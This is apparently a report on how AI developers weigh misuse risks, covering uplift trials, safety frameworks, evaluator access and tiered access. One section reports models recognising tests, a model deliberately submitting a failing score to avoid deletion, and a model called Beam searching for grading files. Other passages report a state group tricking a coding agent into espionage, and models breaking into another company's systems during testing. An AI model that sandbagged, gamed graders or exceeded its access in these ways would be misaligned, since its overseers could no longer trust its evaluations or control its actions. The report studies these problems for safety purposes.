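Experiments can improve the guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions of how much AI would help people in a laboratory trial with the actual result. The superforecasters came closer than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. On the number of misuses, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between evidence that a system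 can do something harmful, tests of how well it does it, and records of people using it that way. Only those records come close to a count, and they leave out misuses that nobody noticed.

The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. Hanke and colleagues want someone to review the risks and benefits of certain biological models before developers train them, when dangerous data is still easy to leave out. They found no existing method for assessing the benefits of such models, and their framework doesn't give a numerical score. They suggest asking whether a model has a clear near-term use in public health and whether a less dangerous approach could achieve the same thing. The second question also matters when using Anderljung and Hazell's formula. If a safer model would give users $8 of the $10, withdrawing the dangerous one costs only $2 per use.

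Secrecy about how a filter works also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's figures for how often it is wrong. But Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best when few people know how it works, as with speed cameras.

### Who bears the cost

Using an average value per use can understate the loss from a filter. The filter in the example costs users $100,000 because it blocks 10,000 uses worth an average of $10. But a filter for dangerous biology will mostly block biologists, and a filter for hacking will mostly block people who secure networks, and their uses may be worth far more than $10. If the blocked uses were worth $1,000 each, the loss would be $10 million and the filter's ratio of harm prevented to use lost would fall from 36 to 0.36. A developer therefore needs to know whose requests its filter refuses as well as how many.

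The people who suffer the harm may also get none of the benefits. In the example, a hundred people each lose $50,000, perhaps their savings, while others gain $10 at a time. The Value Ratio treats these as amounts of the same thing, so enough small gains can outweigh any number of large losses. The ratio also depends on what counts as misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell admit is a contentious and political question.

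Crootof's factors are more useful here because they include who suffers, whether those people would find out, and whether they could get redress. A developer can't include these factors in either ratio, but it can act on them. For instance, it could compensate fraud victims with money it earns from the model's users, so that the people who benefit from the model also pay for its harms. Compensation wouldn't be enough for an epidemic, because no payment would make up for the deaths.

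## How much evidence of danger is enough?

To weigh the harms of a release against its benefits, a developer needs to estimate how much harm the release would add, and for rare disasters that estimate is mostly judgement. The developer often has to decide before it knows what its model lets people do, so it needs a rule for acting on unclear evidence. The leading AI companies have rewritten their rules several times since 2023.

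### Marginal risk in six steps

A model that gives accurate facts about a deadly virus sounds dangerous, but Wikipedia may give the same facts. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and knowledge already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They wrote about open-weight models, but the steps suit other releases too. One of the threats they worked through was fake sexual images of real people:

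1. **The threat.** The assessor names the misuse and the people behind it. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Existing risk.** People did this with Photoshop long before image generators existed. By 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The software itself has spread too widely to contain.
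4. **Evidence of added risk.** With further training, an open-weight model can produce sexual images of a specific person, and people with no skill in photo editing can then use it. Users can easily get round its safeguards. Several real cases have caused clear harm.
5. **Ease of defending.** Some of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Websites can still take down versions made specially for this purpose.
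6. **Uncertainty.** Offenders may move to small, anonymous or encrypted services, where neither moderation nor new laws would have much effect. Better safeguards on future models wouldn't change the ones people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models add considerable risk in this case. In February 2024, they found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Such a conclusion can quickly become outdated, and the surge in AI-discovered flaws in 2026 is a good reason to repeat the assessment.

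They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They said these six couldn't show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though this didn't make them wrong.

A developer can't decide whether to release a model from the steps alone. They leave out the benefits, which the Misuse-Use Tradeoff includes, and they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also don't set a limit on how much added risk is acceptable.

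### The rising baseline

The main objection to using marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models each increase the risk by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk is 2.6 times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers do not consistently specify which one they mean.

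The baseline for judging a new open-weight model changes as other models are released. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar capability but no comparable evaluations. In November 2026 Reflection AI introduced an open-weight model called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's biological abilities with those of twelve other open models, including gpt-oss and newer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. All thirteen beat the reference score for human experts on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. When a new model is judged against existing ones, it can outscore experts and still be found to add almost nothing to the risk.

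*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Companies that compare themselves with rivals reply that strict safeguards prevent little harm if wrongdoers can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer when others proceed with less caution, but acknowledges that a moving baseline may lead to "risk creep".

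Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt that companies can accurately compare the risks of their own models with those of competitors' models. A company rarely knows exactly what a rival's model can do or how the rival protects it. Even if it knows, lowering its safeguards exposes more users to accidents such as bad medical advice. Wrongdoers may also do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

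The companies' reply is strongest when the rival model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. A rival that offers only a hosted service can still improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but either step would achieve less if another company had lowered its own safeguards in the meantime.

Developers could make the problem visible by reporting risk against both a fixed baseline and the latest models. They should also give the increase in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same paper warns about counting models that competitors are only expected to release, because each company might then behave recklessly, assuming the others will. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point about researchers who publish because they expect someone else to.

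### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers, are the easiest evidence to gather. They show what a model can do by itself. Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology, while experts scored 21%. But a novice who can look up answers may still lack an expert's ability to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers, or the manual skill to do the lab work.

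In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model. A single success proves that the model can give such help, but not that people without the specialists' knowledge would get it too. If the specialists fail, others with more time or better methods might still succeed.

A controlled trial measures uplift, the improvement in people's ability to do a harmful task when a model helps them. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare the results. This comes closest to measuring marginal risk before a release, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers also can't let volunteers make a weapon, so they have to use written plans or harmless substitutes.

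Records of real misuse are the only direct evidence that people are using a model to cause harm. They are enough to establish that people use models to make fake sexual images. But they come too late to inform the original decision to release a model, and a rare catastrophe might happen before there is any record of misuse.

### What uplift trials have found

Recent trials have given very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models greatly helped novices with biology work done at a computer. The 57 novices answered biology questions or did programming tasks such as designing DNA fragments, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that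 had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so more skilful users might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without being taught how, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

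Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also had more people get through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

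*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, in which researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested a model before its release. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with the model, another with the internet only, and a third planned with the internet and then revised the plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

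The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as material if the model raised some score by at least 10% of the scale and the rise was statistically significant, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this threshold. The developers then changed the model's training and filters, and when the trial was repeated, the model fell below the threshold.

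Setting the threshold first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But this threshold is demanding, because a model could greatly improve the plans people wrote from scratch and still not count as giving material uplift if it didn't also improve plans they already had. The trial also shows that impressive answers are weak evidence of uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be of expert quality or better in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the chemical plans didn't meet the threshold.

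### What a null result is worth

Suppose 30 novices try a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them fail. That sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show that novices can't do it. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all 30 fail is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

A trial of 30 people would produce no successes 21% of the time if the true success rate were 5%, and 4% of the time if it were 10%. By the usual 95% standard, zero successes in that trial would therefore rule out rates above roughly 10%, but not lower ones. In general, zero successes among *n* people rules out rates above about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 people, all of whom must fail.

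A rate of 1% can matter a great deal when the harm is an epidemic. If a thousand people tried, about ten would succeed.

Measuring uplift takes still more people, because it requires comparing two groups. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model raised the success rate from 1% to 2%.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved so much harder than expected that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it 2.6 times. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, again with a wide range. So the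 trial is good evidence against a huge effect in 2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one. It is also weak evidence about today's much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case.

Reflection AI's trial of Beam was far smaller. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledged that the trial was not statistically significant and treated it as one piece of evidence among several, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

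The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi but not with the internet alone. And if one person in ten scores above zero, the true proportion could be nearly 40%. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and Reflection AI cited this outlier as a reason to be cautious about the comparison. But the outlier may be the most important result for judging the danger, since a single capable person could cause an epidemic.

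### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this weak, the decision to restrict a model depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Some argue that developers should restrict a model only after someone has demonstrated harm, or at least a real increase in risk. Otherwise, they say, imagined dangers could justify any restriction, and no developer could ever prove its model safe. Safety would indeed be hard to prove, because ruling out a 1% success rate would take hundreds of people for each threat and each new model, and the result would be out of date within months.

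Others argue instead that developers should restrict a model until they can rule out serious danger. Supporters of this view point out that proof of harm may come only after a disaster, and that a failure to find danger often means the test was too small.

Anthropic followed a version of the second view in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. Williams and colleagues report Anthropic's explanation that evaluating models for dangerous abilities is "inherently challenging" and takes longer as they approach a threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in the decision was an internal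 trial in which the model gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons.

Anthropic's decision to release the model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it is easy to defend because most users lost little. The more users lose from a restriction and the harder it is to undo, the more evidence it should require. An unresolved worry is enough to justify a filter that blocks few legitimate requests and that the developer can remove if the worry proves unfounded. Withdrawing a widely used model requires much better evidence.

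Nobody can undo the release of open weights, so the developer should need stronger evidence of safety before publishing them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise argue that open-weight developers should act on earlier warning signs than developers of hosted models, whose safeguards absorb some of the risk. Z.AI, one of the organisations behind this framework, releases open-weight models itself. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* disagrees, though it concedes that removing an open model's safeguards is sometimes trivially easy.

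### What the companies' frameworks require

The leading companies' safety frameworks now combine both views, and many add an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In 2026 OpenAI said of its forthcoming model Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Like Anthropic a year earlier, it treated this uncertainty as a reason to act.

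The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) contrasted this provision with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

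Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen company frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model that could do little more than public models with weaker security. Meta's framework rated a model "critical" only if the harmful event wouldn't happen without it, so a similar model from anyone else could keep Meta's below that level.

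Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July provides for published risk reports and external review, with separate appendices on competitors and the old safety levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the February version's risk reports as more transparent but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

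Under rules like these, a company might restrict a model because it can't rule out a danger, then lift the restriction because a rival's model poses the same danger. Lifting it is defensible if the rival's model is equivalent, but the company usually judges this itself.

### When models recognise tests

Most of this evidence is reliable only if a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That is becoming less certain because models are getting better at recognising tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

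Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Opus 4.6 disclosed this suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. A model may also hide what it can do. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid being deleted. If a model did this in a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer might wrongly conclude from the low score that it was safe to release.

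During its biology tests, Beam searched its computer environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. In one test, it often submitted plans that it assumed would satisfy the grader, and these received little or no credit. Its low score on that test partly reflects a wrong guess about the grading, so it is a poor measure of the most Beam could do.

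### Why outside evaluators need deeper access

Companies increasingly ask outside organisations to check their models for dangerous capabilities, and a voluntary US framework also gives the government early access to some models. But evaluators who can only send requests and read the answers may be unable to tell whether a model can't do something, won't do it or is pretending. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

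| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| White-box | Examine the model's internal activity in full and train it further | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

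Even with black-box access, evaluators benefit from a version of the model without filters or refusals, because the public version's filters can hide its full abilities. The model's written reasoning can help them distinguish a refusal from a genuine failure. If they can also train the model further, they can find out what someone with a copy of the weights could make it do. Access to its internal activity may reveal abilities that don't show up in its answers.

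Evaluators also need to know how the company ran its own tests, and they need time. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can hardly design new ones for an unexpected ability, let alone run an eight-week laboratory trial.

An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a dishonest one could misuse an unfiltered model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice.

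## How much access should be given, and to whom?

Outside evaluators may need to retrain a model or examine its internal activity, but most people just want to use it. A developer can therefore offer different people different levels of access to the same model. In 2023 Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face described these levels as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the gradient as running from fully closed models, through staged release and hosted services, to downloadable weights and full openness. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness.

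### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights gives legitimate users the most freedom. They can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect, and repeat one another's experiments. The only barrier to misuse is whatever the developer built into the model, and that can sometimes be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar with only about a hundred examples. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about modified versions, which nobody is required to test before use.

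A developer can try to limit how people use or modify the copies of a model it gives away. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes encrypted weights that work well only with a secret key, and a model so sensitive to changes that further training ruins it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle because the model runs on somebody else's computer. Such protections may still be necessary for self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection.

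Leaving out part of the software is also a poor way to limit access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the code that generates its replies. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough about a dual-use technology to do good with it but too little to do harm.

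### Weights on application

A developer can send a model's weights only to people who apply and are eligible. This keeps out casual wrongdoers and still lets researchers study the whole model. Applying takes some time, and the process shuts out people without the backing of a university or company. The restriction fails as soon as one recipient passes the files on.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It approved researchers for access case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already passing the files directly from one computer to another. Within days, a programmer had published software for running the smaller versions on a laptop.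 In July, Meta offered the next generation, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

Such leaks are hard to prevent when many people have the weights. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. With a thousand, it is more than 99%. Sharing weights on application can therefore work for a handful of partners, such as the four that OpenAI named for GPT-2, but probably not for a whole research community. The LLaMA leak is much weaker evidence that leaks do harm than that they are hard to prevent, since the best hosted models of the time were more capable.

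### A hosted service with filters

A model is both a tool that people can use and information that they can copy, and a hosted service lets people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane argues that structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or making their own. The obvious control of this second kind is keeping the weights private, but capping the number of requests also helps, because it makes training a copy on the model's answers harder.

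Shevlane's main example is the service that OpenAI built around GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged more sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also accept a narrow application and reject a broad one. For instance, a company could build a mathematics tutor by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the tutor declines to answer a question about politics. OpenAI could then check what the tutor was sending to GPT-3 and notice if it had turned into a general chatbot.

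Legitimate users lose the freedom to inspect and change the model, and filters block some of their requests. Shevlane suggests restoring part of this freedom without giving users direct access to the model. Users could propose changes for the developer to vet, and researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model and get back only the results.

Filters fail mainly because an attacker's request can look just like a defender's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.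 Anthropic detected the campaign, but detection would have been much harder if the group had been running its own copy of the model.

Detecting an attack spread over many requests usually requires keeping records, which some customers don't want. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected this to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews an alternative that looks for patterns across related requests without letting staff read them. That would give users more privacy, but outsiders would need a way to check that it detects as many attacks as keeping records does.

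### Trusted access

Trusted access keeps the hosted service but relaxes its filters for users the developer has vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published software flaw. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary settings refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. The same model wrote the demonstration when it had the settings for verified defenders. The second request was to use the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even with the defenders' settings, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists such as professional network testers, built the attack and tried it on a test server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

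Under trusted access, honest users who aren't approved lose the most, and approved users have to give up some time and privacy. The system fails if the developer approves a dishonest person or a thief takes over an approved account. Someone might also get in through a vendor. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic's Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports of unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems.

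These failures are easier to repair than a leak of weights. If one in 200 approved users is dishonest, a developer with a thousand users has five accounts to find and close, but it could do nothing if those five people had the weights.

### Internal use only

A developer that keeps a model to itself prevents misuse by customers, but denies everyone else the benefits. It can reduce this loss by sharing the model's outputs. In 2020, for example, DeepMind gave biologists predictions from its AlphaFold 2 program about the structure of the covid virus without giving them access to the program.

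Even if a developer keeps a model internal, thieves can steal its weights and employees can misuse it. It can also harm outsiders during testing, before any of them has access to it, whether the cause is the model's behavior or the testers' mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. The models had obtained login credentials and found a previously unknown flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the press's description of the models as having gone rogue, and blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

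### Matching access to risk

Developers have often chosen among these levels without a clear procedure. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called the choices "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for which parties to trust.

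They proposed that each company fill in a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are kinds of access: a chat window, an interface for other programs, a service for further training, and the weights. The company would mark each cell according to the evidence that giving that group that kind of access would be safe and beneficial. It would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

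The grid shows a company's reasoning, so outsiders can dispute a particular cell. But it can mislead if the company treats the cells as independent. After a leak like LLaMA's, weights meant for the research community are available to the public too. The evidence for giving weights to any large group should therefore be nearly as strong as the evidence for publishing them.

Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers, each with its own conditions of access:

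| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and AI literacy | Research and development | The most capable and consequential work |
| Users | Anyone, even anonymously | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Vetted organisations with a suitable purpose |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Not public |
| Records | None required | Identity and usage | Identity, full logs and the system's origins |

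The tier depends on what the system can do, how independently it acts, how much is at stake where people use it, and what it is for. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies to the whole system. A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Within a tier, systems with better evidence of safety get broader access.

This rule is simple and hard to game, but it will sometimes restrict too much. Toh and Jain put any system sold for operational use in fields such as aviation or financial markets in Tier 3. A modest program that helps an airline with its operations would face the same conditions as a frontier model, even if nobody could do much harm with a copy. The rule would avoid this if the stakes raised the tier only when the system was also capable of serious harm.

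### Separating abilities within one model

Both proposals would give or withhold a model as a whole, though a virologist and a network engineer need different parts of its knowledge. The most reliable way to keep a model from learning virology is to leave virology out of its training data. But making a version for each profession this way would require training a separate model for each one, which is too expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that produces all the versions in a single training run.

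GRAM adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared core learns from them only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a module chosen at random is sometimes switched on so that the core gets used to working with or without it. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in its own module. The developer switches this module off for the public and on for approved virologists. The output of each of these modified layers is

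*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and code, plus a small amount of material on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared GRAM with five separately trained models, one trained on none of the four subjects and four trained on one each. GRAM came close to matching these models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lacked, with a fifth of the computation for training. The researchers also tried to restore the missing subjects by training the models on about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed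 material. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separately trained models, and much better than a model trained on everything and then trained to forget.

GRAM had a clear advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. They measured what fraction of an ordinary model's training would be enough to match each model at predicting text on the removed subjects, so a lower score means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60 and the separately trained models scored 0.85, because their training data still included unlabelled papers on those subjects. This matters in practice because no company can label everything it collects from the internet.

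Part of the 0.60 score reflects general skill with language, which helps a model predict any text, so the score does not show that the model still knows most of the subject. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous. Removal worked better in larger models, but the models tested had 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and even the largest was tiny by current standards. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 560 times as many as the largest model tested.

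Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Some subjects may overlap too much to separate, as vaccine and weapons research partly do. If the method works on frontier models, developers could remove the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. That would be a partial exception to Shevlane's view that there is no sweet spot. However, someone with enough data and computing power could still train the model on what was removed.

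### How vetting works

A developer that can switch abilities on and off still has to decide whom to switch them on for. OpenAI has run a vetting program for cyber defenders since February 2026. The program, now part of a product called Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access, as OpenAI explains on its help page:

| | Who can get it | Intended work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Reviewing and repairing code | Nothing |
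| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the GPT-6.2 models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, controlled research on flaws | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2, and access to specialised cyber models |

OpenAI first checks who the applicant is. Individuals must be at least 18. For businesses, OpenAI may review the whole organisation instead of checking each person's identity. It also considers the applicant's purpose, and may ask about their defensive work and skills. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

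Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular employees or projects. Businesses may not resell the access or build it into products for their customers. The most powerful option, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need phishing-resistant login protection. Some filters still apply to approved users, and OpenAI monitors for misuse.

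This kind of vetting is good at confirming applicants' identities but much worse at revealing their intentions. A dishonest employee of a real security company would pass most of the checks, so monitoring accounts and being able to close them matter at least as much as the application form. The rule about permission is also hard to enforce, because a model usually can't determine who owns the network it is attacking.

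OpenAI's program for life scientists relies more on applicants' institutions. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that is open only to approved organisations. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. Biologists who don't need the specialised model can apply for a lower level of access. *Trusted access for life sciences* explains that this level covers OpenAI's general models, and that information about applicants and their plans helps the company recognise people without a legitimate scientific need. Relying on institutions makes sense in biology, where universities and companies often have safety staff, but it leaves little room for a scientist who works alone.

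### Choosing among honest applicants

Vetting can exclude people who seem dangerous, but a developer may still want to admit only some of the honest applicants, at least at first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its cyber program, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A smaller group is easier to monitor but leaves more defenders without access. There are at least three ways to choose the members.

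One criterion for granting access is need. A laboratory that can't do its research with an ordinary model has a better claim than one that only wants a faster model. Need is a fair test, and it keeps out people who have no use for a dangerous capability. But far more people may pass it than the developer can supervise, and a fraudster can invent a research project.

Another test is whether the applicant can protect others. If a company repairs a program that thousands of hospitals use, all of them are safer, including those that never applied for access. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. It applies the same idea to biology in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which announces that the company will pay for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind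 to build defences against biological threats. This test gets the most protection from a short list of recipients, but it tends to favour large suppliers, so the developer also has to look for small projects that many others depend on. For example, OpenAI offers some of its security tools to selected maintainers of important open-source software.

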